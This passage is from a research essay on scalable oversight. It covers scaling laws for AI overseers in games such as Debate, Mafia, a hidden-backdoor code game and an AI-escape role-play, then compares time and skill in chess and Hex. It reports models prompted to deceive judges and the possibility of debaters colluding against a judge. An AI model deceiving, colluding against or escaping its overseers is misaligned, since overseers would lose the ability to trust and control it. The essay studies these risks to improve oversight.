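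Suppose the lower plateau is at a game rating of 900 and ends at a general rating of 1150, the upper plateau starts at a general rating of 1300, and the slope α is 2. The upper plateau is then at a game rating of 900 + 2 × (1300 − 1150) = 1200. A model with a general rating of 1200 has a game rating of 1000, and a model with a general rating of 1400 plays no better than one at 1300.

To test this shape, Engels and colleagues had models write programs for a counting game. Players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the count to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The results showed all three parts of the shape, with an upper plateau once models had found the best strategy. Some of the weaker models deviated from the curve, possibly because Chatbot Arena measures what people like as well as intelligence.

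The full curve has four parameters, which is a lot to estimate from 14 models. For each game, the researchers therefore compared it with a straight line and with two versions that had a single plateau. They chose among these fits using the Akaike information criterion, under which an extra parameter is worth adding only if it makes the data more than 2.7 times as likely. A game may have an upper plateau even if the chosen fit lacks one, because the models may not have reached it or the data may have been too noisy to show it.

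### Debate

In Debate, the judge read the transcript of three rounds of argument between two AI debaters. The judge counted as the overseer and won by choosing the right answer. The questions came from four existing sets, 20 from each.

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' rating to stay flat because debate is adversarial. When the same model argues both sides, a stronger model makes a better case for both the wrong answer and the right one. Results were similar on QuALITY's short stories and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, both ratings were mostly flat.

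The flat line suggests that a judge could remain effective against much more persuasive debaters, but 20 questions is a small sample. If each pair of models went through each question once, the win rate in a single cell would have a 95% margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Averaging over the 13 models that took part in Debate would reduce the margin for each judge to about 6 points, or somewhat more because the same 20 questions recur.

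Engels and colleagues also assume that the debaters really oppose each other. Advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, or might be better at arguing for certain views whether or not those views are true.

### Mafia and the other two games

In Mafia, five villagers try to find the player who is secretly the Mafia. Each night the Mafia player eliminates someone, and each day the survivors talk, then vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers, who act as overseers, win if they vote out the Mafia player. The Mafia player wins when only one villager remains.

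Ratings in both roles rose roughly in a straight line with general ability, but the villagers' ratings rose faster. More ability therefore helped detection more than deception, at least with the one combination of player numbers that Engels and colleagues tried. The uneven teams may explain part of the difference, because a better villager model improves five players and a better Mafia model improves only one.

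A steep line for overseers helps only if the overseer improves. If the overseer stays the same while its opponent gets stronger, the slope of the opponent's line determines how fast the overseer's chances fall. When the two slopes differ, the gap in general rating isn't enough to predict success. Suppose the overseers' slope is 2, the opponents' slope is 1, and the lines cross at a general rating of 1200. An overseer rated 1100 trails an opponent rated 1200 by 200 game points and wins 24% of the time. With the same general gap of 100 points, an overseer rated 1300 is level with an opponent rated 1400 in game points and wins 50% of the time. An Elo-gap curve therefore holds only for an overseer at a particular level, much as a time curve holds only for a particular judge and overseen model.

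In Backdoor Code, a game about hidden flaws in programs, the opponents' line was steeper. Stronger opponents succeeded more often because more of their flaws worked, not because the flaws were harder to notice. In Wargames, a role-play about an AI trying to escape its monitor, overseers improved with general ability while opponents hardly did.

### Chains of overseers

One way to oversee a much stronger model is to split the gap into steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that a chain of n steps works is the product of the chances for each step:

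P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The formula becomes simple if game ratings rise point for point with general ratings in both roles, so that α is 1. Let Δ be the general gap between the first overseer and the final model, and A the overseer's advantage at equal ability. A is positive if catching deception is easier than getting away with it. In a chain of n equal steps, each opponent has a general rating Δ/n points above its overseer's, so the overseer trails by Δ/n − A game points. The chance of success is

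P = [1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − A)/400))]^n

At a general gap of 400 points, an overseer with no advantage is 400 points behind in a single step and succeeds 9.1% of the time. With two steps, it is 200 points behind in each and succeeds at each 24% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds only 0.24 × 0.24 = 5.8% of the time. An overseer with a 400-point advantage is evenly matched in a single step and succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, it leads by 200 points in each and succeeds at each 76% of the time, or 58% overall. With three steps, it succeeds at each 82% of the time, or 56% overall.

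| Steps across a 400-point gap | No advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50% | 91% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 58% | 94% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 56% | 94% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52% | 93% |

Dividing oversight into smaller steps makes each step easier, but every added step is a chance to fail. Even with a 400-point advantage, the overseer would lose about 9% of the time to an opponent of equal ability, so a long chain eventually fails. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the overseer has no advantage. As the advantage grows, the best number of steps approaches Δ × ln(10)/400, where Δ is the Elo gap. That is 2.3 steps for a gap of 400 points and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500.

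Using a chain of overseers instead of one makes little difference across a 400-point gap, but it helps much more across a 2,000-point gap. Engels and colleagues mention the US limit on core damage in nuclear reactors, 1 in 10,000 per year, as the kind of standard they would like oversight to meet. To fail only once in 10,000 attempts across a 400-point gap, a single overseer would need an advantage of 2,000 points, and the best chain would still need about 1,920. Across a 2,000-point gap, using 12 steps instead of one would reduce the required advantage from 3,600 points to about 2,200.

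The risk also builds up if developers have to repeat the whole process and a single failure is permanent. With a 94% chance of success each time, the chance of never having failed drops below half after 12 rounds.

These calculations treat the steps as independent. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps, and they note that one step may affect the next, which could make errors compound or shrink. For instance, if all the models in a chain share a blind spot, a trick that fools the first overseer may fool the others too. The calculations also assume that a model becomes trustworthy once its overseer has won. But losing a game of Mafia doesn't make a model honest, so developers would need a way to turn a model they have caught deceiving into one they can trust.

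### Predicted success at a 400-point gap

For each of the four games, Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to find the best number of steps and its chance of success. They assumed the lines continue without a plateau, even though a 400-point gap is wider than the 274 points their models covered.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises | Predicted success at 400 points |
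|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (TruthfulQA) | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

A judge who flips a coin in Debate is right 50% of the time, so Debate's 51.7% success rate looks far better than the rest but is only 3.4% of the way from guessing to perfection. Engels and colleagues mention this 50% floor, but the Elo formula they use doesn't include it. Under that formula, a judge who is right 51.7% of the time is 12 Elo points ahead of the debaters. If the formula started from 50% instead of zero, the same judge would be about 580 points behind.

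A chain of judges can't help such a judge either. If the debaters' line is truly flat, the first judge does no better against a slightly stronger model than against a much stronger one, and each further step adds another chance to fail. For example, two judges who guess would both be right only 25% of the time.

Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win the other games. This seems wrong for Mafia. If each day's vote eliminated a player at random, the villagers would get two chances to eliminate the Mafia player before losing. When the game starts at night, they would vote among five players and then three, winning 1 − (4/5 × 2/3) = 47% of the time. When it starts by day, they would vote among six and then four, winning 38% of the time. The predicted 13.5% is far lower. A clever liar could make villagers do worse than chance by turning them against one another, but the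 fitted lines may also have fallen below a minimum win rate that the formula leaves out.

In an online summary of the work, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers write that the chance of success falls quickly to zero once the Elo gap passes about 1,000 points. That can't be true of Debate, where the chance of success never drops below 50%.

All four games are also simplifications. The researchers told the models to deceive because they couldn't retrain the many closed models. A model trained to deceive over a long period might behave differently. In Wargames, describing an escape is much easier than carrying one out.

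### Chatbot Arena as a measure of ability

The general ratings have problems too. Chatbot Arena now calculates them with the Bradley-Terry model, which relates ratings to win rates as Elo does but fits all the votes together. The model assumes that the votes are a fair sample.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many versions of a model privately and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Even if the versions were equally good, some would score higher by luck, so the best score would be too high. To check this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the site. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

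LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the two scores' margins of error overlap. It estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this gain disappears as new votes come in.

Errors of this size hardly matter for Engels and colleagues' study, because a 17-point difference only moves the expected win rate from 50% to 52.4%, and their models spanned 274 points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 2 of 57,477 votes is enough to change which model ranks first. That hardly matters here either, since it shows that the leaders were almost tied, not that voters confuse strong models with weak ones.

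Training on the site's data could distort the ratings more. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, whose questions resemble those on Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Chatbot Arena data from 0% to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. Against a single opponent, that increase would equal about 200 Elo points, or three-quarters of the range that Engels and colleagues studied. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the site itself.

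*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users, not how well it performs in long and consequential tasks. This is a problem for a study of oversight, because an opponent also needs to be persuasive to fool a judge. A rising line for opponents could then partly reflect persuasiveness on both axes. The flat line in Debate would be more surprising, since models that leaderboard visitors found more persuasive were no better at getting judges to choose the wrong answer.

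Ratings for everyday chat can also bunch together at the top. On the November 22 leaderboard from Arena (2026), as the site is now called, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. Claude Fable 5.2 had 1,502, one point fewer than the older Claude Opus 4.6. If the scale hasn't changed, Gemini 4 Carbon is 424 points above the weakest model that Engels and colleagues used, so researchers could now test the 400-point predictions directly.

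### Does the judge need the debate?

A rising line for judges in Debate could mean that stronger judges are better at weighing arguments, or just that they know more of the answers. TruthfulQA has no hidden text, so a judge can answer its questions without help. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter has to ask the judge the same questions without a debate.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had done this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, whose experiment Engels and colleagues used as the model for their version of Debate. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets to create several kinds of gap. In three sets, the questions were about an article that only the debaters saw. In five others, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, everyone had the same information but the debaters were more capable. The last set combined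 text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than alone. But all of them did best when they could read the article themselves. When everyone had the same information, the results were mixed:

- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better alone than with a debate.
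- GPT-3.5 did better with a debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, did better alone.

Most of the rise in judges' ratings on TruthfulQA could therefore come from what the judges already know. If so, the rise would not continue on questions that only the overseen model can answer. QuALITY is a better test because the judges couldn't see the stories, and judges' ratings rose with general ability there too.

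Kenton and colleagues also gave the debaters Elo ratings, based on how often each persuaded the judge in debates against the others. Judges were somewhat more accurate when stronger debaters argued about an article the judge couldn't see, but debater strength made little difference on the other questions. Arguing for the truth was easier for the models, though this advantage didn't clearly grow with their rating. These results agree with the flat line that Engels and colleagues found, since the judge's accuracy changed little as debaters got stronger.

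Three rounds of debate were also no better than one, and asking judges to reason before answering either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy.

The models had no training in debate, and their developers had trained them to be honest, which may have weakened the dishonest side. Engels and colleagues also relied on prompting, so neither experiment shows how debaters would argue after being rewarded for winning.

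### Does honesty pay?

A high success rate can also be misleading if the overseen model is usually honest. Kenton and colleagues found that when a single adviser could choose which answer to defend, judges were just as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. On the questions without an article or images, the adviser chose correctly 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would have scored 84% without providing any oversight.

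Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. They run each question twice, once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one, and record how strongly the judge believes it each time. The agent score difference is

ASD = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

where p_true is the probability the judge gives the true answer after the AI has argued for it, and p_false is the probability it gives the false answer after the AI has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is 0.29, using natural logarithms. A judge who believes everything gives both a probability of 1 and scores zero, however honest the AI happens to be. A positive score means that an AI seeking the judge's approval does better by telling the truth.

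In a small test, GPT-4o mini judged 100 grade-school mathematics questions, and some of the AI advocates had a calculator. This test's version of the score equals 2 × (p_true − p_false), so its maximum is 2. Debates scored 1.37 to 1.42, compared with 1.24 for a judge working alone and 1.23 for one who read a single argument. Judges who could question a lone adviser scored only 0.28 to 0.37, so questioning seems to have made them easier to manipulate.

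Debate had a modest advantage over no help. For a judge whose two probabilities add up to 1, moving from 1.24 to 1.42 means raising the average probability of the right answer from about 81% to 86%. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found that the reward for honesty in debates was larger when the AIs were more persuasive, but they tested only five combinations of model and tools. They call the experiment a demonstration and suggest that later work also look at worst cases, because a single dangerous action could cause a catastrophe.

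The win rates in Engels and colleagues' games measure how often deception fails, but not whether the same model would have gained more by being honest, which matters if developers want to use the overseer's verdicts for training.

### When the ability gap is a poor guide

An Elo-gap curve relies on the assumption that general ability can predict how well one model oversees another. The debates that Elasky and colleagues ran on programming and logic problems suggest that other factors can be important too. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts on the stronger model's answers. The improvement is measured in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

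| Debater and judge | Problems | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

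The larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same gap on the same programming problems, about 9 percentage points, but debate clearly helped one pair and made no significant difference to the other.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, critic and judge were about equally good at this, even though the critic was better at solving the problems. The gpt-oss judge had checked the answer itself in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 31% of those after a full debate.

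*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes an error by this judge. The critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, although the code contained no such case, and then confidently rejected the criticism. The critic had already supplied the evidence, so a stronger critic would not necessarily have helped.

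In the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting wrong answers is the kind of mistake that Wen and colleagues saw increase after training for approval.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, so general ability could explain their success instead of these two conditions. The result also depends on the instructions, since a simpler prompt cut the larger Qwen pair's gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

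Elasky and colleagues recommend two checks before using debate on a new kind of task. One is to test whether the critic beats the judge on a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong, and the other is to read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. The set of known answers is easy to build for programs that a computer can test, but much harder for research proposals or long experiments.

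## Time and skill compared in chess and Hex

Researchers can compare a time curve directly with an Elo-gap curve only if both come from the same decisions. No oversight experiment has provided such data, but board games do. Chess players have ratings, clocks record their time, and computers can often determine whether a move was a mistake. If a given cut in a player's time always hurt their play as much as a fixed drop in rating, experimenters could measure whichever was easier and convert it into the other.

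However, these players are choosing moves and don't face persuasion as judges do. A chess opponent can set a trap but can't argue that a bad move is good, and both players see the whole board. Chess is therefore a fairly simple setting for testing whether time and skill are interchangeable. If they aren't interchangeable there, they probably aren't in oversight either.

### Amateurs and experts in solved endgames

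Computers have solved chess for every position with at most six pieces, producing tables that show whether each position is a win, draw or loss under perfect play. A move is a blunder if it worsens that outcome for the player making it. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these tables to grade 24.6 million moves by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 by top players in international tournaments. They left out lost positions, where no move can make the outcome worse.

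They measured a position's difficulty by the share of the available moves that are blunders, which is also how often someone moving at random would blunder. Real players do much better. Their error rates roughly follow an equation in which a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder:

error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here β is the share of moves that are blunders. The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players, which gives these error rates:

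| Share of moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

By this equation, a tournament player in the most dangerous positions errs about three times as often as an amateur in the safest ones. Likewise, in the recorded games, players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of the available moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

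Error rates fell smoothly as ratings rose, then levelled off near the top. But amateurs rated 1200 made fewer mistakes than amateurs rated 1800 when the share of possible moves that were blunders was 20 percentage points higher in the stronger players' positions.

This is compatible with the Elo formula, which gives a player with a 600-point lead an expected score of 97%, because small differences on each move add up over a game. Suppose a game contains 20 moves on which a mistake would be serious, and the weaker player errs on 6% of them and the stronger player on 3%. The weaker player gets through all 20 without a mistake 29% of the time, and the stronger player 54%. A judge's verdict is a single decision, more like one move than a whole game, so a large gap in ratings might make only a small difference to it.

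### Seconds left on the clock

To measure the effect of time, Anderson and colleagues used amateur games in which each player had three minutes for all their moves. The error rate was high in the last few seconds but hardly varied when players had more than about ten seconds left. Difficulty again mattered more. With 8 to 12 seconds left, players rated 1500 to 1599 made fewer blunders than similar players who had over a minute left but faced positions 20 points more difficult.

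The flat stretch doesn't prove that longer thought is useless. The clock shows the time left for the rest of the game, so a player with a minute left may still spend only two seconds on the next move. The times also weren't assigned at random, and players who run short may be slower or may have had a harder game.

When Anderson and colleagues separated the moves by difficulty, rating and time left, they found that extra time reduced errors by a larger proportion for stronger players and by a smaller proportion in more dangerous positions, so no fixed number of seconds is equivalent to 100 rating points. Giving a stronger and a weaker player more time widens the relative difference between their error rates.

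To compare the effects of difficulty, skill and time, the researchers trained a program to predict which moves were blunders. Half the moves in the sample were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 75% of the time when given only the difficulty of the position, 55% when given only the two players' ratings, and 53% when given only the time left. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve its accuracy.

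Skill mattered more when the position was exactly the same. For 25 positions with more than 500 recorded blunders each, the program predicted errors with 62% accuracy from the player's rating, 54% from both players' remaining time, and 63% from rating and time together.

A factor can have a strong influence and still predict poorly if it varies little in the data. If players made most moves with more than ten seconds left, time could be decisive in the rest yet predict little overall. Cutting every player to three seconds would probably have a large effect.

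Anderson and colleagues' measure of difficulty also doesn't carry over to oversight. When a judge chooses between two answers, half the options are always wrong, and the difficulty depends on how convincing the wrong one looks. People may not be good at estimating that in advance. In an online quiz, 720 chess enthusiasts saw pairs of positions, with the players' ratings and remaining times, and said which one had led to a blunder. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program.

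In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The player to move had a forced win in each example, so there was no long-term reason to give it up. Anderson and colleagues don't explain these cases, but the cases show that a higher rating doesn't guarantee a better decision.

### Why longer thought goes with more mistakes

Players who spent longer on a move were more likely to blunder, even in identical positions. Slow thinking may not have caused the mistakes. Suppose players spend five seconds on easy positions and err in 2% of them. In hard positions they spend 30 seconds and err 20% of the time, but would have erred 30% of the time after only five seconds. The extra thought prevents a third of the mistakes in hard positions, yet the error rate is still ten times as high for slow moves as for fast ones.

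The pattern persists in identical positions because a position's difficulty can depend on the player. Someone who has learned the winning method plays it at once, while someone who hasn't must work it out.

Professionals with hours to think show the same pattern as amateurs in three-minute games. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022), in *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, studied more than 80,000 moves from tournament games in which both players were rated at least 2500 and had at least two hours each. They skipped each player's first 15 moves, which professionals often memorise, and graded the rest with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person.

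Faster moves were better, even after Sunde and colleagues allowed for the complexity of the position, the gap between the best and second-best moves, and the time left. They explain this with a version of the evidence-gathering model that Ratcliff and McKoon described. In this version, the decision maker doesn't know beforehand how different the options are. A player who soon sees that one move is clearly better plays it, so a player who is still thinking after ten minutes hasn't found a clearly better move, often because the choice is close or confusing.

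Sunde and colleagues found that players with more time left made better moves, but only when comparing moves that had taken equally long. A simple comparison hides this benefit because players with plenty of time also think for longer, and moves that take longer tend to be worse.

An organisation that oversees AI could get a second opinion when a reviewer takes unusually long to decide. This does not mean that reviewers should hurry.

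### Trading training for search in Hex

Game-playing programs allow cleaner experiments, because a researcher can set exactly how much computation a program uses and repeat the test thousands of times. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and try to connect opposite sides of a board. The programs learned by playing against themselves. At each move, a neural network suggested promising moves and a search explored them, so a program could be strong because of its training, its search or both.

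Jones trained about 200 networks on boards of different sizes and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. He played the snapshots against one another in about 700 million matches and calculated Elo ratings from the results. Between random and perfect play, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points.

He then varied how many positions some of the snapshots could search, from 1 to 512. On the largest board, ten times as much training could reduce the search needed by a factor of about 15. A program that needs to examine 300 positions per move could therefore manage with 20 after ten times the training. After another tenfold increase it would need between one and two, and training beyond that couldn't reduce the search any further.

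This is a true exchange rate between time and skill, at least if search stands for time and training for skill. On Jones's figures, a tenfold increase in search is worth about 425 Elo points (500 divided by the base-10 logarithm of 15). But the rate applies only where extra search still helps. As search increases, each snapshot's rating rises little at first, then steeply, then levels off.

Jones also describes a toy game that shows where a constant rate could come from. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has computing power, and whoever has the highest number wins. If one player draws n numbers and the other draws m, the first wins with probability

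P = n / (n + m)

The odds of winning are then n to m. Twice the computing power gives a two-thirds chance of winning, and ten times gives odds of ten to one, a gap of 400 Elo points. The Hex programs came close, gaining 500 points per tenfold increase, which implies that a player with twice the training wins about 70% of the time. Jones suggests that each player may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its computing power, but says the similarity could be a coincidence.

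In the toy game, only the ratio of the players' computing power matters, so doubling both changes nothing. If oversight worked the same way, doubling a judge's time would not help when the overseen model also doubled the effort it spent on its case.

### What more search is worth in chess

Other programs show how quickly the value of thinking time can fall. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, built a program called Obscuro for Fog of War chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. They played versions with different time limits against each other, 10,000 games per pair. The Elo formula converts the results into these gains:

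| Time per move | Score of the version with more time | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 to 1/8 second | 56.4% | 45 |
| 1/8 to 1/4 second | 56.5% | 45 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 second | 56.7% | 47 |
| 1/2 to 1 second | 54.0% | 28 |
| 1 to 2 seconds | 53.7% | 26 |
| 2 to 4 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |
| 4 to 8 seconds | 52.4% | 17 |
| 8 to 16 seconds | 52.3% | 16 |

Each gain has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the fall from 45 to 16 is real, but the last three rows don't show whether the gain is still shrinking. Together the eight doublings, which amount to 256 times as much thinking, add about 240 points. That is about the same as Obscuro's lead over the top-ranked human player, whom it beat in 16 of 20 games, although 20 games leave the size of that lead quite uncertain.

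Doubling search in Hex was worth nearly three times as much as the best doubling here, possibly because more calculation can't reveal a hidden piece. A debate judge who can't see the story has a similar problem.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) measured a program for ordinary chess over a much wider range of search. Braun trained a network for 2.5 days on one computer with eight graphics processors, then rated it through matches against fixed settings of Stockfish. He also trained a network one-thirteenth the size on positions and results from the larger network's practice games.

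| Searches per move | Full network | Gain from the row above | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 2,873 |

The amount of search needed to gain a rating point therefore rises steeply. To gain 100 points, the full network needed about 1.6 times as much search between 100 and 1,000 searches, and about 5.4 times as much between 10,000 and 100,000. Each rating has a margin of error of about 50 points, so the difference between the last two gains could be luck, but the overall decline in gains is far too large to be. The deepest searches also explored up to 16 lines at once to save time, which can make search less efficient and may explain a little of the decline.

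With 100,000 searches, the small network was still rated 241 points below the full network with 10,000. It was roughly level with the full network at 1,000 searches, since the two ratings' margins overlap. Matching the full network therefore took the small one about a hundred times as much search.

In another of Braun's tests, a small network needed much less extra search to match its teacher. This network, a different one but also about 13 times smaller than its teacher, trailed it by 291 points when both made 64 searches per move. It caught up when allowed 850, about 13 times as many. The networks differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the time needed to make up for lower ability can grow as the stronger side thinks harder.

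That small network could make only 186 searches, not 850, in the time its teacher needed for 64. This left it 166 points behind. A calculation based on size alone would have suggested that the two were equally efficient.

Giving both sides more search sometimes widened the gap between them. An earlier small network trailed its teacher by 176 points with 25 searches each and by 258 with 250 each. Braun attributes this to search amplifying the better network's judgement. The stronger amateurs in Anderson and colleagues' data also gained more from extra time. But this isn't a general rule, as the gap in the table went from 417 points to 378, a change well within the margin of error.

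Chess programs' ratings kept rising as computing power grew, which might seem to contradict these diminishing returns. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected their results from 1957 to 2019 and found that each tenfold increase in computing power went with a rating 242 points higher. The team behind Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, had estimated 200 points. The relation held over a hundred-million-fold increase in computing power.

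These figures compare different programs. Programmers redesigned their software as computers got faster, so each new program could use the extra power in ways the previous one couldn't. Braun's curve shows what happens when the program stays the same.

### Human hours and better AI models

Outside games, the clearest measure of how much time a stronger AI model can save people comes from *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by the AI-testing nonprofit METR. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a stronger model, Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast on this task.

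General Elo ratings may not show such a difference. On Arena's November 2026 leaderboard, a later version of Fable was one point below Opus 4.6. If Fable 5 would have scored about the same, a nearly twofold difference in working time came with almost no difference in chat ratings. One task can't establish a general rate. The figure of 1.8 applies to the result after eight hours, and people aiming for an easier or harder result might have saved a different share of their time.

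METR also uses human time to measure how difficult tasks are. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. To measure it, the researchers estimated how long skilled people need for each of 170 tasks. RE-Bench, a 2024 collection of research tasks, was one of the three collections they used. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

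The hours in a two-hour horizon describe the task, much as the share of blunders described a chess position. They don't mean that the model works for two hours, or that a person with two hours matches it. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. To learn how time and ability trade off, an experimenter would still have to vary how long people or models get for the same task.

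*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, and that they did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments. Scoring arguments is close to what a debate judge does, so a rate measured on software could mislead when applied to oversight.

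### When time converts into Elo

A constant exchange rate requires the weaker player's curve to be a stretched copy of the stronger player's. If f(t) is the stronger player's performance with time t, and g(t) is the weaker player's, there must be a single number k such that

g(k × t) = f(t)

for every t. The weaker player then always needs k times as long, and k measures the gap between them. In Hex, k was about 15 for a tenfold difference in training, as long as the stronger program still had some search to give up. In Braun's chess experiments, k was about 13 for one pair of networks and about 100 for another pair with almost the same difference in size. If the weaker player's ceiling is below the stronger player's performance, no value of k works.

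Even when k is constant, converting it to Elo points requires knowing how many points an extra minute adds, and that number changes along the curve. A time limit that weakens a player by 100 points at one level of play may weaken the same player by only 20 at another.

The reading experiments suggest that the exchange rate between time and skill is even less steady for judges. People answering QuALITY questions did about as well in 45 seconds as in 5 minutes, but much better when they had time to read the whole story. If the Elo formula treated guessing as its floor, going from 45 seconds to 5 minutes would add nothing, while going from 5 minutes to about 20 would add roughly 485 points. Any single rate fitted to these results would be badly wrong over most of the range.

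Persuasion could make the conversion between time and skill fail altogether, because no amount of extra time can make up for a judge's lower ability if a skilled deceiver uses that time to mislead the judge further.

An oversight experiment could test whether extra time makes up for lower ability at a steady rate by giving a stronger and a weaker group of judges the same cases under five or six time limits. A shorter limit would be a fair substitute for lower ability on those cases if the weaker group needed about three times as long at every level of accuracy, but not if the multiple kept growing as accuracy rose.

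## Whether the curves can be extended to superhuman systems

Even if an experiment found a steady exchange rate between time and skill, the rate would cover only the judges and models tested. Any figure for systems far beyond human ability has to come from extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to the results and extending it past the range anyone has measured.

### Where extrapolation has worked

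In Hex, a formula fitted to small boards predicted how programs would do on larger ones. Jones varied the board from 3×3 to 9×9 and, for each size, plotted the best Elo rating that any program reached with a given amount of training. Every plot was flat at the level of random play, then rose in a roughly straight line, then flattened at perfect play. One formula with five constants described all seven sizes.

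Each extra row and column multiplied the training needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9×9 board needed about 118,000 (7⁶) times as much as a 3×3 board. When Jones fitted the formula to small boards only, it still predicted the larger ones accurately, and the error shrank exponentially as he added more small boards to the fit.

Jones also looked for sudden jumps in the ratings, which might have meant a program had discovered a key idea. He found none, but says this could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. Hex also has a known ceiling, because another program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could see where the curve had to end. He could also check each prediction by training programs on the larger board. Nobody knows the ceiling for oversight of superhuman systems, and nobody can check predictions about it in the same way.

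Researchers have also tested extrapolation well beyond board games. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for how AI systems improve with size, data or computation. With a single "break", or change of slope, it is

y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁ × f)

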